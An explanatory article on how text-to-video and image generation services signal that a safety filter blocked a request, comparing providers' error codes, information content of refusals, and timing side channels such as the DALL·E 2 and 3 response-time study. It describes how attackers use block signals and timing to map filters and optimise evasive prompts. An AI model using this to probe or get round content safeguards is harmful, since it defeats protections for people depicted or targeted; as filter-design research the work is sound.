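# How text-to-video systems reveal that a prompt was blocked, and what this means for filter design

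## Safety filters in a text-to-video system, seen from outside

A text-to-video system turns a written prompt into a short video, now usually with sound. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported in November that Google's newest video model makes clips of up to 15 seconds and lets people edit them by conversation. Such systems can also produce gore, faked events or sexual images of real people, so providers add safety filters, which are automatic checks that can stop a request or hold back a finished video.

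Providers publish their content rules but reveal much less about how the filters apply them. Still, users can often tell from the response whether a filter blocked their prompt. A *block signal* is anything in a response from which a user can infer that a filter stopped the request. Examples include an error message that mentions policy, a video that never arrives, or a reply that comes back too soon for the model to have made anything. Honest users need these signals to find out what went wrong, but people looking for wording that the filters miss can use them too.

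### From prompt to video

A harmless request, such as one for eight seconds of a lighthouse in a storm, first goes through the input filter, which checks the prompt before the model generates any video. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual designs. One is a classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe using either the words themselves or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents their meaning). The other is a list of sensitive words and phrases. If the filter flags the prompt, the request ends there, and the provider has used very little computing power on it.

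Some systems then rewrite the prompt. Google offers a language model that rewrites prompts for its Veo video models, adding description, camera movements, speech and sound effects, because more detailed prompts give better videos. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, the feature is on by default for Veo 2, and the system returns the rewritten text only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Google built the rewriter for quality, not safety, but it makes the filters harder to study from outside, because a user who sees only the response can't tell whether a filter checked the original text, the rewritten text or both.

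The system next generates the video, which is the step that takes the most computation. An output filter then checks the finished video, its frames or its sound before delivery. In the typical version that Peng and colleagues describe, the filter samples frames, runs an image classifier on each one, and rejects the whole video if any of them is classified as harmful. If the lighthouse video passes, the user can download it.

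Not every system has both filters. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, compared seven models and services:

| System | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wan, CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo (open-source) | no | no |
| Hailuo, Kling (commercial) | no | yes |
| PixVerse, Seedance (commercial) | yes | yes |

Anyone can check the open-source entries by running the code. The commercial entries are harder to verify because outsiders have only the company's statements and the service's behavior as evidence. The commercial entries also describe particular versions, and a provider can add a filter at any time.

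### Sora 2 as a documented case

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in September 2025, describes in some detail how the system blocked content before and after generation. Before generation, text and image classifiers checked what the user submitted, and a flag from either one stopped the system from making a video. After generation, a second layer checked the result. It included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a model that takes in several kinds of media and that OpenAI trained specifically to reason about its content policies.

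OpenAI intended the output layer to catch violations that the input blocks had missed. The safety models scanned video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene, so a clip with harmless images could still be blocked for its dialogue.

The same prompt could also get different results depending on who sent it and when. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it believed were under 18, and even stricter ones to videos based on an uploaded image or video in which its classifiers detected a possible minor. It blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature for sharing their likeness. After outside testers attacked the system, OpenAI adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds.

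OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The API (the interface through which other programs send requests) closed on September 24, on the schedule OpenAI had given developers in March. A notice at the top of OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, which remains online for reference, confirms the closure, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists no replacement. Sora 2 still matters here because its design is publicly documented and because recent attack research, including that of Peng and colleagues, tested it.

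### Why the answer comes later

Video services usually run each request as a background job, because generation can take minutes and holding a connection open that long would be fragile. Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* gives a range from 11 seconds to 6 minutes, with the longest times at peak hours. The API immediately returns an object that identifies the job. The user's program then has to poll, or check at intervals whether the job has finished.

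The Sora API worked the same way. A developer submitted a prompt and received a job number with a status, typically "queued" or "in_progress". OpenAI recommended checking the status every 10 to 20 seconds or registering for an automatic notice when the job ended. The status eventually changed to "completed" or "failed". If the job completed, the developer could fetch the video.

The service responds in stages. It acknowledges the request, sends a series of status reports, and then returns a result. A filter might act at any stage, so the service could reject a prompt on submission or accept the job and fail it later. An accepted job therefore doesn't prove that the prompt has passed the input filter, because the service may only have put the request in a queue.

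### The filters as one function

Attack researchers mostly ignore this machinery and reduce it to a yes or a no. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *T2V-OptJail*, treat all of a system's filters together as one black-box function, a process whose answers an outsider can observe but whose workings remain hidden. For a prompt P:

F(P) = 1 if a filter blocks P

F(P) = 0 if P passes

A block counts as 1 whether it happens before or after generation. Liu and colleagues use this value as a penalty when they score candidate prompts, so a reliable block signal matters a lot to an attacker.

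The notation F(P) implies that the result depends only on the prompt, but an output filter checks the video, and the model can make a different video from the same prompt each time. Veo 3 lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random process, but Google warns that a seed doesn't guarantee the same result. So a borderline prompt can pass on one attempt and fail on the next without any change to the filters. Sora 2's thresholds also vary with the user's age, so F depends on the user as well. It is safer to read F(P) as the outcome of one attempt by one account at one time.

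Papers from 2026 split the function in two. Chen and colleagues write the whole system as

Y = f_post(g(f_pre(X)))

where X is the prompt, f_pre the input filter, g the video model, f_post the output filter and Y whatever reaches the user. Read from the inside out, the formula is the path that the lighthouse took, minus the rewriting. Chen and colleagues also use f_pre and f_post for the filters' verdicts, again with 1 for blocked and 0 for passed. On that second reading, and with V for the video that the model makes from P, the two forms fit together simply: F(P) = 1 if f_pre(P) = 1 or f_post(V) = 1. Peng and colleagues state the same condition the other way round, so that the system accepts a prompt only if the text passes and the resulting video passes too.

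The chance of getting through is then a product:

Pr(F(P) = 0) = Pr(f_pre(P) = 0) × Pr(f_post(V) = 0, given that f_pre(P) = 0)

Suppose that the input filter lets through 80 of 100 prompts, and the output filter then passes 90% of the videos made from them. Seventy-two users get a video and 28 don't. The input filter stopped 20 of those 28 requests before the model had done any work, and the output filter stopped the other 8 after the provider had paid for a full video. Someone who observes only the single function F can count the 28 but can't tell how many each filter stopped, unless something else in the response reveals it.

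### What an outsider can see

How much an outsider can see depends on the service. Peng and colleagues assume that the attacker sees fairly little, namely whether the system accepts a prompt and returns a video. Chen and colleagues add "any available API feedback", which can be a lot. For each Sora job, OpenAI provided fields for the status, progress, creation and completion times, and an error code with a message. Providers differ widely in what they put in such error fields.

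In both papers, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, its training data or the design of the filters. A user can read the published policy but can't see the score a classifier gave a prompt or the threshold for blocking it. Usually the user also can't see which filter acted.

Researchers who build the filters themselves can look up each verdict instead of inferring it, as they must with a commercial service. Open-Sora 1.1, an open-source model, comes without filters, so Liu and colleagues added their own, including an input filter based on CLIP, a model that measures how well texts and images match. Results from such a setup don't necessarily carry over to commercial services.

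### Three questions behind one failed request

If the lighthouse video never arrives, concluding that the service blocked the prompt because it broke the rules means answering three separate questions.

Whether the request failed is the easiest question to answer, because the user can check for a "failed" status or a missing file. But Peng and colleagues note that a system may return a sanitized video instead of a refusal, so the job looks successful even though a filter has interfered.

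Providers don't always distinguish a filter's block from other failures. Google warns that Veo 3.1 sometimes blocks a video because of "safety filters or other processing issues with the audio", and it doesn't charge the user in either case. A user who is told only that the audio was the problem still doesn't know whether a filter acted.

A blocked prompt does not always break the service's policy. Filters sometimes block requests that the policy allows (false blocks) and sometimes let unsafe videos through, and OpenAI measured these two errors separately for Sora 2. A harmless prompt can also lead the model to produce a video that does break the rules. An output filter that stops this video has worked correctly, but the block doesn't show that anything was wrong with the prompt.

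The possible combinations look like this:

| What happened | Did the request fail? | Did a filter cause the failure? | Does the prompt break the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct block | yes | yes | yes |
| False block | yes | yes | no |
| Technical fault, allowed prompt | yes | no | no |
| Technical fault, forbidden prompt | yes | no | yes |
| Missed violation | no | – | yes |

The first four rows look identical to a user who sees only "failed". An error message or the response time may help distinguish a block from a technical fault, but neither shows whether the filter was right. Judging that requires comparing the prompt with the published policy, and the prompt may not contain the necessary information, such as whether a person consented to the use of their face.

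## What a user receives when a request is blocked

Most video services tell developers more than a bare "failed" when a filter blocks a request, but how much more varies a lot. The least informative response is an *empty output*, which contains no video, or a black one, and gives no safety reason. In an *explicit refusal*, the service says that it stopped the request for policy or safety reasons. Some refusals include a code that shows whether the filter blocked the prompt or the finished video. The most informative refusals give a category of harm, such as violence or hate.

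A user who requested the lighthouse video might therefore get an empty reply, a general message about filtered content, a code for a blocked output, or a code that means "celebrity". These are ordered only roughly by how much they reveal, since a response can identify the category of blocked content without the stage at which it was blocked.

### Empty outputs and black images

Segmind resells access to ByteDance's video model. Its *Seedance 2.0 Error Guide* draws on 4,367 calls to two versions of the model, 1,158 of which failed. Some replies arrived with HTTP status 200, which signals success, but contained neither a video nor an error message. Segmind classes these as infrastructure faults and recommends sending the request again. That may well be right, but a filter that dropped videos without an error message would produce the same empty reply.

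A "failed" status alone gives the user little information about the cause. According to an unofficial copy of Kling AI's developer documentation, the notice Kling sends when a job changes status has separate fields for the status and a message, so a program that reads only the status can't distinguish a block from a crash.

In earlier image generators, the equivalent of an empty output was a picture in which every pixel was black. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which describes an automated attack on the filters of image generators, assumes that the attacker always finds out when a prompt is blocked, and gives the black image as an example of how. Returning a black image is convenient for programmers, because software that expects a picture still gets one and doesn't need separate code for a refusal. It also makes blocks easy to detect automatically, since a script only has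 to check whether all the pixels are black. But if a prompt asks for a dark scene, such as an unlit cellar, a genuine result might look much like a block.

A user who gets a black image can tell which filter acted only if they know how the system works. Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, had a filter that compared the finished picture with 17 unsafe concepts, according to Yang and colleagues. In a system with only that filter, a black image means the model made a picture and the filter rejected it. If the system also checks prompts, a black image could mean the model never ran.

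Research on video attacks has kept the convention as a way of scoring. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure how closely the videos from their attack matched the prompts. They compared each prompt with a caption of the resulting video, using CLIP to turn both texts into embeddings, and calculated the cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the embedding of the prompt and v is that of the caption. The value is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ.

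A blocked prompt produces no video, so there is no caption to include in the average. Liu and colleagues therefore treated every blocked request as though the system had returned an all-black video. The caption of a black video has little in common with most prompts, so blocked requests lower the average.

Some invented numbers show why the gap matters. Suppose that 60 of 100 prompts pass, with an average similarity of 0.30, and that a black video scores 0.10. The average over all 100 prompts is then

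0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22

Leaving out the blocked prompts would give a score of 0.30, but an attack that got a single prompt through could then score as well as one that got all 100 through. Under the black-video rule, the score combines how many prompts got through with how well the videos matched them, so 0.22 could also come from 100 videos that all passed but matched their prompts poorly. Liu and colleagues report the attack success rate separately, which helps to tell these cases apart. The rule also doesn't show what the commercial services in their experiment (Pika, Luma and Kling) sent back after a block.

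### Refusals without details

A user who receives a general refusal knows that a filter stopped the request, if the message is accurate, but has to guess the rest. In *Content Filtered*, a post on Google's developer forum, RO_DION shared an error from AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out its models. The message cited Google's safety filters and suggested removing specific names or sensitive descriptions. A reply explained that the error can refer to either the prompt or the model's potential output, although the suggestion seems to concern only the prompt.

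Luma, which makes the Ray video models, uses a general refusal in its current API. The job ends with the state "failed", an empty list of outputs and the code content_moderated. According to Luma's *FAQ*, the API returns this same code whether the prompt, a reference image or the generated output was blocked.

Besides the code, Luma's *Error handling* describes a second field that gives the reason in words. One of its common values is "Generation output was flagged by our content moderation system." The code alone indicates only a general refusal, but this message also shows that the block happened at the output stage. Anyone assessing how much a service reveals therefore has to read the whole response, including the explanatory text.

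Luma's older Dream Machine API gave more detailed reasons. Luma's *Errors* lists "Contains blacklisted words" and "Advanced prompt moderation failed" as separate reasons for a failed job, and a third message for an uploaded image that didn't pass. The first means that the prompt contains a word on a list, and the second means that Luma's language moderation classed the prompt as unsuitable. Knowing which one applies helps an honest user, because replacing a word is much easier than working out what's wrong with a whole description. The separate messages also show an outsider that there are two text filters.

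Luma doesn't explain why the newer API has a single code, content_moderated, but it does explain another vague error message. If a user asks about a job that belongs to another customer, the API returns the same "Generation not found" as for a job that doesn't exist. Luma says this keeps people from finding out which job numbers are real. So the company has considered what its error messages reveal, though that doesn't prove that the same concern led to content_moderated.

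### Codes that name the stage

Many providers return different codes for blocked inputs and blocked outputs, so a developer learns more than the single yes or no of F(P). In the earlier example of 28 failed requests, counting the codes would show 20 blocked prompts and 8 blocked videos.

Runway's *Task Failures* describes one of the clearest systems. A code that begins with SAFETY.INPUT means that moderation rejected something the user supplied, and one that begins with SAFETY.OUTPUT means that it rejected the result. The last part of the code gives the likely source, so SAFETY.INPUT.TEXT points to the prompt, but Runway warns that this part can be wrong. If several inputs would fail, Runway reports only the first one it tested, so a user who fixes the prompt may then find that the reference image is also rejected.

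Runway also has codes for failures that aren't blocks. Codes that begin with INTERNAL.BAD_OUTPUT cover videos that its systems rejected because of poor quality or a system error. INPUT_PREPROCESSING.INTERNAL means that the service hit an error while trying to run the moderation check. A developer can therefore tell whether the filter blocked the request or malfunctioned, which a plain "failed" wouldn't show.

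Black Forest Labs, an image service, makes the same distinction with two statuses. "Request Moderated" means that the filter flagged the prompt or input image before processing began, and "Content Moderated" means that it flagged the finished image. Both come with an empty result, so a developer who checked only for an image couldn't tell them apart.

Amazon's Nova Reel video model responds differently depending on whether the input or the output is blocked. According to AWS's *Video generation models*, a blocked input causes an immediate error, with a message asking the user to adjust either the text prompt or the input image. If the output filter blocks the generated video, the job ends as "Failed", with a message that the content filters blocked it, and Amazon doesn't save the file to the customer's storage. Amazon uses the same error type for a blocked input and an unsupported video length,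 so a program has to read the message to tell them apart.

MiniMax, the company behind Hailuo, uses code 1026 for sensitive content in the input and 1027 for sensitive content in the generated video, according to its *Query Video Generation Task Status*. Users can receive 1026 at submission or later. MiniMax's *Create Video Generation Task* shows the code in a rejection at submission. An example in *Query Task*, which documents a newer version of the API, shows a job that MiniMax accepted and later marked as failed with the same code. Users can therefore tell from the code whether the input or the video was blocked, even when the timing doesn't make this clear.

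These codes can also be evidence of how a system works. The comparison by Chen and colleagues lists Hailuo as having an output filter but no input filter, yet MiniMax's code for sensitive input suggests that it does check prompts. MiniMax may have added the check after the version that Chen and colleagues examined, or they may have missed it.

Google's Veo responds differently depending on whether a filter blocked the input or the output. Google Cloud tells developers that an error message about a possible policy violation means the input triggered a filter, while receiving fewer videos than requested means a filter blocked some of the output. A developer who knows this and gets three videos after requesting four can tell that one was blocked. Google Cloud's *GenerateVideoResponse* also defines fields for the number of videos the filters removed and the reasons.

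All four videos come from the same prompt, so the count from a single query shows how many of four different results passed the output filter. Three passes out of four suggest that the prompt usually gets through, though four videos are too few to be confident about the rate.

### Codes that name the category

Veo's error messages can include eight-digit numbers that Google calls support codes. Google Cloud publishes a table that assigns these codes to twelve categories: child, celebrity, video safety violation, dangerous content, hate, other, prohibited content, third-party content, sexual, toxic, violence and vulgar. Google's sample message attributes the block to the input image and ends with the code 15236754. The table lists that code under "celebrity", so the message reveals both the stage at which the request was blocked and the category.

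A category code doesn't always mean that the content was harmful. Google rejects requests for videos of children unless the developer has set the option for generating people to "allow_all" and the project is on an allowlist. A maker of toy advertisements could get the "child" code only because the account lacks permission, and another customer with permission could get a video from the same prompt.

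The table also lists 25 codes for its twelve categories, including five for prohibited content and three for "other". Google doesn't explain how the codes within a category differ. They might stand for different filters or rules, or be left over from older versions. Someone who collected enough of them could perhaps work out the pattern, and would then learn more from a code than from its published category.

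ByteDance's cloud service, Volcengine, gives more detail about some blocks than others. Its *错误码* ("error codes"), last updated in December 2025, lists separate codes for sensitive content in the input text, input image, input video and output video. Two of the input-text codes are more specific, one for violence and one for a "severe violation". Another group of messages, for text and images, includes a label and sub-label for the risk. The message for a blocked output video mentions only possible "sensitive information", with no label or sub-label.

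Volcengine's list covers a whole platform of models, so some of its codes may not apply to Seedance. But the errors Segmind collected from Seedance 2.0 include the same code for a blocked output video, plus two that aren't in the list, one for sensitive audio and one for a video that may run into copyright restrictions. Segmind is a reseller and its guide isn't official documentation, so this is only a hint that ByteDance has made the codes for finished videos more specific since December 2025.

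A service could reveal even more by returning the filter's scores. For images, Google Cloud defines fields for a score in each safety category, rounded to one decimal place, and for a list of blocked entities that the filter found in the request. It defines no such fields for videos. A category shows the user what kind of problem the filter found, while a score also indicates how serious the filter rated it. If two pictures passed with violence scores of 0.1 and 0.6, only the scores would show that the second was closer to being blocked.

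Black Forest Labs lets developers set moderation strictness from 0 (strictest) to 6, with 2 as the default, but doesn't return scores. If the service blocks a picture at one setting and allows a similar one at another, the developer can roughly estimate where the content falls on that scale. Most developers presumably want the setting for ordinary reasons, such as making horror posters.

The main formats compare as follows:

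| Service | Response to a blocked input | Response to a blocked output | Does it name a category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Veo | error message, sometimes with a support code | fewer videos, with a count and reasons | yes, one of twelve |
| ByteDance (Volcengine) | separate codes for text, image and video | a code for the output video | for some inputs |
| Runway | code beginning SAFETY.INPUT | code beginning SAFETY.OUTPUT | no |
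| MiniMax | code 1026 | code 1027 | no |
| Amazon Nova Reel | error that names the text or the image | failed job with a message about the filters | no |
| Luma, current API | content_moderated | content_moderated, sometimes with a sentence about the output | no |
| Black Forest Labs (images) | "Request Moderated" | "Content Moderated" | no |

### Developers and everyone else

Nearly all of these codes go to developers. Someone who types a prompt into a website sees only what the company chooses to display, which may be much less. Luma's API, for example, has a distinct code for moderation, while its help site describes a vaguer error. Manoila explains in *What is the Generation Failed error and do my credits get refunded?* that "generation failed" can mean an outage, maintenance, or a prompt or image that triggered the moderation filter. A website user can't separate these causes as a developer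 can with one line of code, even though both may be using the same company's models.

Independent developers make the same choice when they build video generation into their own apps. Runway advises them to treat the last part of its codes as diagnostic information and not to show the codes to users. Developers who follow this advice may still reveal a block by accident. Runway tells them not to retry a request that moderation rejected, but allows retries after an internal fault. If their app shows "Please change your prompt" after a rejection and "Please try again later" after a fault, the user learns about the block without seeing a code.

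Resellers can also change what users see when a request is blocked. Some of the Seedance errors in Segmind's guide begin with "ByteDance video API error" and then repeat the original message. Another reseller could replace them all with "failed". Because the same block can give one user a detailed refusal and another an empty output, any estimate of what a filter reveals has to specify how the user accesses the system.

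### How much information each answer contains

Information theory gives a way to compare these responses. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. An answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare answers carry more than common ones. The average over all possible answers is the entropy:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

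Suppose that a service blocks 8% of requests. (This rate and the ones below are invented.) A pass has a probability of 0.92 and carries only 0.12 bits, because the user expected it. A block carries 3.64 bits. The average for a response that reveals only whether a filter blocked the request is

H = 0.92 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 3.64 ≈ 0.40 bits

Suppose the service also names one of twelve equally likely categories when it blocks a request. This adds log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information to each block response. Passed requests have no category, so the average gain over all requests is only 0.08 × 3.6, or about 0.29 bits.

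Naming the stage adds less, since there are only two possibilities. If three quarters of the blocks come from the input filter and one quarter from the output filter, the stage is worth 0.81 bits per blocked request:

| What the response reveals | Bits added to each blocked request | Average bits added per request |
|---|---|---|
| whether a filter blocked the request | – | 0.40 |
| the stage | 0.81 | 0.06 |
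| one of twelve equally likely categories | 3.6 | 0.29 |

If the stage and the category are independent, the three averages add up to about 0.75 bits per request, and the yes or no makes up more than half of that. So for a service with mostly ordinary customers, removing the category from refusals would take away less information than one might expect from the length of Google's list.

For someone who deliberately sends borderline prompts, the category can provide more information than the verdict. If the filters block half of these prompts, the yes-or-no answer provides one bit, the most it can. The category adds 3.6 bits to each blocked request, or 1.8 bits per request on average. So by this measure, the people who are blocked most often gain the most from detailed codes. The result is the same whether they are attackers or novelists writing battle scenes.

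Real categories won't be equally likely either. If half of all blocks fell under "sexual" and the other eleven categories shared the rest equally, a category code would convey about 2.7 bits instead of 3.6. The user's knowledge lowers the figure further. Someone who asks for a video of a famous actor and gets the "celebrity" code learns almost nothing. The same code would be much more informative after a request for a lighthouse in a storm, because it would suggest that the filter detected a famous face in a scene meant to have no people.

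## What the response time reveals about the filter

Even if a provider removes every code and category from its error messages, the response time can still reveal where it stopped a request, because the stages of a video job take very different amounts of time. If a request fails after two seconds, the model almost certainly hasn't made a video. If it fails after a minute, the model may have finished a video that the output filter then rejected. Security researchers call this a *timing side channel*, a way for outsiders to learn about the inside of a system by measuring how long it takes to respond.

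### Adding up the stages

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which is about detecting harmful content in text chatbots, writes the response time of a chatbot with filters as a sum:

L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

The first three terms are the times that the prompt filter, the language model and the response filter take. T_net is the network delay, which appears twice because each filter may run as a separate service.

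That sum describes a request that goes all the way through. A blocked request takes only as long as the stages it reached, so for a video job it is more useful to write

T = t₀ + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k

Here t₀ is the time spent on the network and in any queue, t₁, t₂ and so on are the times spent in each stage, in order, and k is the last stage the request reached.

Suppose that the network takes 0.5 seconds, the input filter 0.5, the rewriter 3, generation 60 and the output filter 4, and that there is no queue. (These times are invented.) The possible results are then:

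| Result | Stages reached | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The input filter blocks the original prompt | input filter | 1 second |
| The input filter checks only the rewritten prompt, and blocks it | rewriter, input filter | 4 seconds |
| The output filter blocks the video | all | 68 seconds |
| The user gets the video | all | 68 seconds |

The last two results take equally long, but the user can tell them apart by whether a video arrives. So a user whose request fails can identify the stage that blocked it from a rough idea of the response time. In the previous section's example, knowing the stage gave the user 0.81 bits of information per blocked request. A provider that uses one code for both stages, as Luma does, could still reveal that information through the response time.

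Runway and MiniMax name the filtering stage in their codes, so response time adds no information about the stage. It could still distinguish between two filters at the same stage, such as a word list and a classifier, which the codes don't tell apart.

### Fast and slow rejections in DALL·E 2

The best evidence comes from image generators. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) measured how quickly OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 rejected prompts and used those times to work out which filters the systems contained.

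For DALL·E 2, they chose 25 words and names that the system always rejected, including the names of political leaders. They made an altered spelling of each one and alternated between sending the original and the altered version, so that a brief change in server load would affect both. They then took the median response time for each version.

DALL·E 2 rejected all the original words within 0.25 seconds. It also rejected all the altered spellings, but took longer, and the times varied more. The difference between the two average times was more than eight times its standard error (t-test, t(48) = −8.31). A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

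DALL·E 2 probably compared the prompt with a blocklist first, which takes almost no time, and then ran a slower filter on anything the list had missed. The verdicts alone would not have revealed this, because the system rejected both versions of every word.

The number of requests in the experiment is unclear. Villa and colleagues report a total of 100, but five requests for each of 50 spellings would make 250. They also published a smaller version for other researchers to run, with 5 pairs and 50 requests, which fits five per spelling. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the t-test, since the 48 in brackets is the degrees of freedom expected when comparing 25 medians with 25 others (25 + 25 − 2).

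### Two groups of rejections in DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 added a language model that revised each prompt before generation, sometimes softening it. Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's API to send this system a large set of harmful prompts translated into 27 languages. They plotted the response times of 3,329 requests.

Most rejections came within 5 seconds, but a small second group came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a successful image. We would expect these later rejections from a filter that checks finished images, because it can't act until the model has generated one.

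Even DALL·E 3's fastest rejections were slower than DALL·E 2's. The minimum was 1.07 seconds across 4,001 requests to DALL·E 3, compared with less than 0.14 seconds across 274 requests to DALL·E 2.

The API gave only the total time for each request. To time the stages separately, Villa and colleagues used an information leak in ChatGPT, which could also make DALL·E 3 images. As the language model wrote the revised prompt, ChatGPT's servers sent it word by word to the user's browser, although the website never displayed it. The researchers recorded this traffic to see when the revision ended and image generation began. They reported the leak to OpenAI on October 19, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

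In 362 experiments with harmless prompts from a standard collection of image descriptions, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated revision from image generation with an F1 score of 0.99. Revision took less time than this in all but five cases, and image generation took more.

F1 combines two measures of a classifier. If the task is to pick out image generation, precision (P) is the share of durations above the cutoff that really were image generation, and recall (R) is the share of all image-generation durations that the cutoff caught. The score is

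F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and ranges from 0 to 1. Assume that each of the 362 runs supplied one duration for each stage. All 362 image generations were above the cutoff, so R = 1. Five slow revisions were above it too, so P = 362/367, or about 0.986. That gives an F1 of 0.99, as reported.

This score measures how well the cutoff told two stages apart on harmless prompts, not how accurately it detects blocked prompts. The researchers also appear to have chosen the cutoff and scored it on the same runs, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. Without the leak, an ordinary user can see only the total time. Villa and colleagues suggest that someone could estimate how long each stage took by subtraction, but expect this to be less precise.

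In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected 40 errors from DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, which fell into three types. Errors that mentioned the content policy and errors that mentioned a rate limit both came early. Errors of the third type mentioned only an unspecified "issue" with generating images, and all came after the 4.8-second mark.

Villa and colleagues suspect that the "issue" errors came from a filter on the finished image. They may be right, but the internal message described an error during generation, and an ordinary crash at that point would also come late. Judged by timing alone, the rate-limit errors would look like blocks by the input filter.

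### What they measured and what they inferred

The response times are measurements. The filters are inferences, and some of them are much safer than others:

| Measurement | Inference | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 rejected exact words within 0.25 seconds and altered spellings later | a blocklist runs before a slower filter | none that fits as well |
| Rejection times for altered spellings varied more | the slower filter may compare embeddings | any text filter that needs more computing |
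| DALL·E 3 took at least 1.07 seconds to reject a prompt | the filter acts after the prompt revision | a slow filter before the revision |
| Some DALL·E 3 rejections came at about 12.5 seconds | a filter checks the finished image | technical faults late in the process |

Villa and colleagues acknowledge the alternative in the third row. They lean toward a filter after the revision because DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt it had earlier rejected, or the reverse, and a language model may revise the same prompt differently each time. But the images also vary, so a filter on them could produce the same pattern.

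Villa and colleagues combined their findings in a diagram with four filters. The first is the language model's own refusal, found only in DALL·E 3. The others check the text of the prompt, its embedding and the finished image. Response times are much better evidence of when a filter runs than of what it is. The researchers say that their evidence supports the order of the filters, but that their suggestions about how each one works also draw on earlier research and OpenAI's published descriptions.

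The researchers didn't need timing to test whether DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used the same filters. They sent 84 harmful prompts to both systems and compared the verdicts. DALL·E 2 rejected 8 prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, and DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted. Some of these disagreements could be chance, because DALL·E 3 didn't always treat the same prompt the same way. The researchers also took 100 of the most problematic revised prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into images and sent them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. Together, these comparisons are fairly good evidence that the filters differed.

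Nobody can repeat these experiments on the original API because OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from it on May 12, 2026. Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also remove the last version from ChatGPT. The exact response-time cutoffs were unlikely to last anyway. Villa and colleagues expected average response times to change as OpenAI updated the systems, but they thought the general shape of the distributions would hold.

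### Why the gap should be wider for video

No published study appears to measure filter timing on a text-to-video service. Any claim about video is therefore an extrapolation from text-to-image systems, providers' disclosures about their services, and calculations based on how long each stage takes.

Response times for input blocks and output blocks probably differ more in video systems than in image systems. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025), which measures the speed and power use of open-source video models, explains that even a few seconds of video usually require hundreds of frames and dozens of denoising steps, in which the model gradually turns random noise into a picture. In DALL·E 3, rejections fell into two groups about 7 seconds apart. If a video model takes a minute to generate a clip, an output block would take at least a minute longer than an input block.

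Early failures are better evidence than late ones about which stage blocked a request. Google gives a minimum of 11 seconds for Veo 3.1, so a request that fails after 3 seconds almost certainly hasn't produced a video. A failure after 3 minutes is harder to interpret, because the request may have spent most of that time waiting, and that delay can make an input block look like an output block.

Research on text models suggests that a small timing gap can still reveal a refusal, though not reliably. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker who shares a machine with another customer and uses how long that customer's language model is busy to guess whether it refused a prompt. With one version of the Qwen model, the attack worked in two of three runs, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.82. (Balanced accuracy averages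 the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing scores 0.5.) The attack reached 0.955 on 44 prompts with a much smaller Qwen model but was unreliable on a Llama model.

That attack depends on refusals being consistently shorter than answers, but a text model can answer some questions in one word. A video service has to generate a whole clip even for the simplest prompt, so a request blocked at the input should always finish much sooner. The experiment also shows that a timing side channel can expose someone else's blocked prompts, at least to an attacker on the same machine.

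### Queues, polling and busy servers

Time spent in a queue can hide even a large gap in response times. Runware, which hosts image and video models, warns in *Rate Limits* that generation takes longer as the queue grows. In *Is there currently an issue with the Gemini API for image generation?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer who logged every request wrote that images normally took between 9 and 40 seconds, but around noon one day some requests began to take up to 5 minutes while others were still fast. This is one developer's experience with images, but video services also have peak hours.

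To see how much a queue can hide, suppose that each request in the invented example first waits between 0 and 180 seconds, with every wait equally likely. An input block now takes between 1 and 181 seconds, and an output block between 68 and 248. A failure before 68 seconds must be an input block, and one after 181 seconds must be an output block. In between, the time is no help, because both kinds are equally likely to produce it. The share of each kind that falls outside the overlap is

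67 / 180 ≈ 37%

So the response time now conveys about 37% of the 0.81 bits, or 0.30 bits per blocked request. This assumes the user doesn't know how busy the service is. Someone who sent a few harmless requests at the same time could estimate the wait and recover some of the lost information.

Whether the service checks prompts before or after they enter the queue matters even more than the queue's length. If it checks them before, every input block comes back after 1 second and every output block takes at least 68 seconds, so the queue doesn't hide which filter blocked the request. Amazon's Nova Reel returns an immediate error for a blocked input, so it seems to work this way.

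Distinguishing two input filters is much harder. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites measured times of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds for models that screen text for chatbots. If two filters differ by one second and share the 180-second queue, only 1 in 180 failures from each filter has a response time that the other could not also produce. The DALL·E 2 experiment would probably not have worked under those conditions.

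Polling makes the times even less precise, since a program can detect a failed job only when it next checks. Google's sample code for Veo checks every 10 seconds. With that interval and no queue, an input block after 1 second would show up at 10 seconds, and an output block after 68 seconds at 70. The two stages would still be easy to tell apart, but a quarter-second difference would not be visible.

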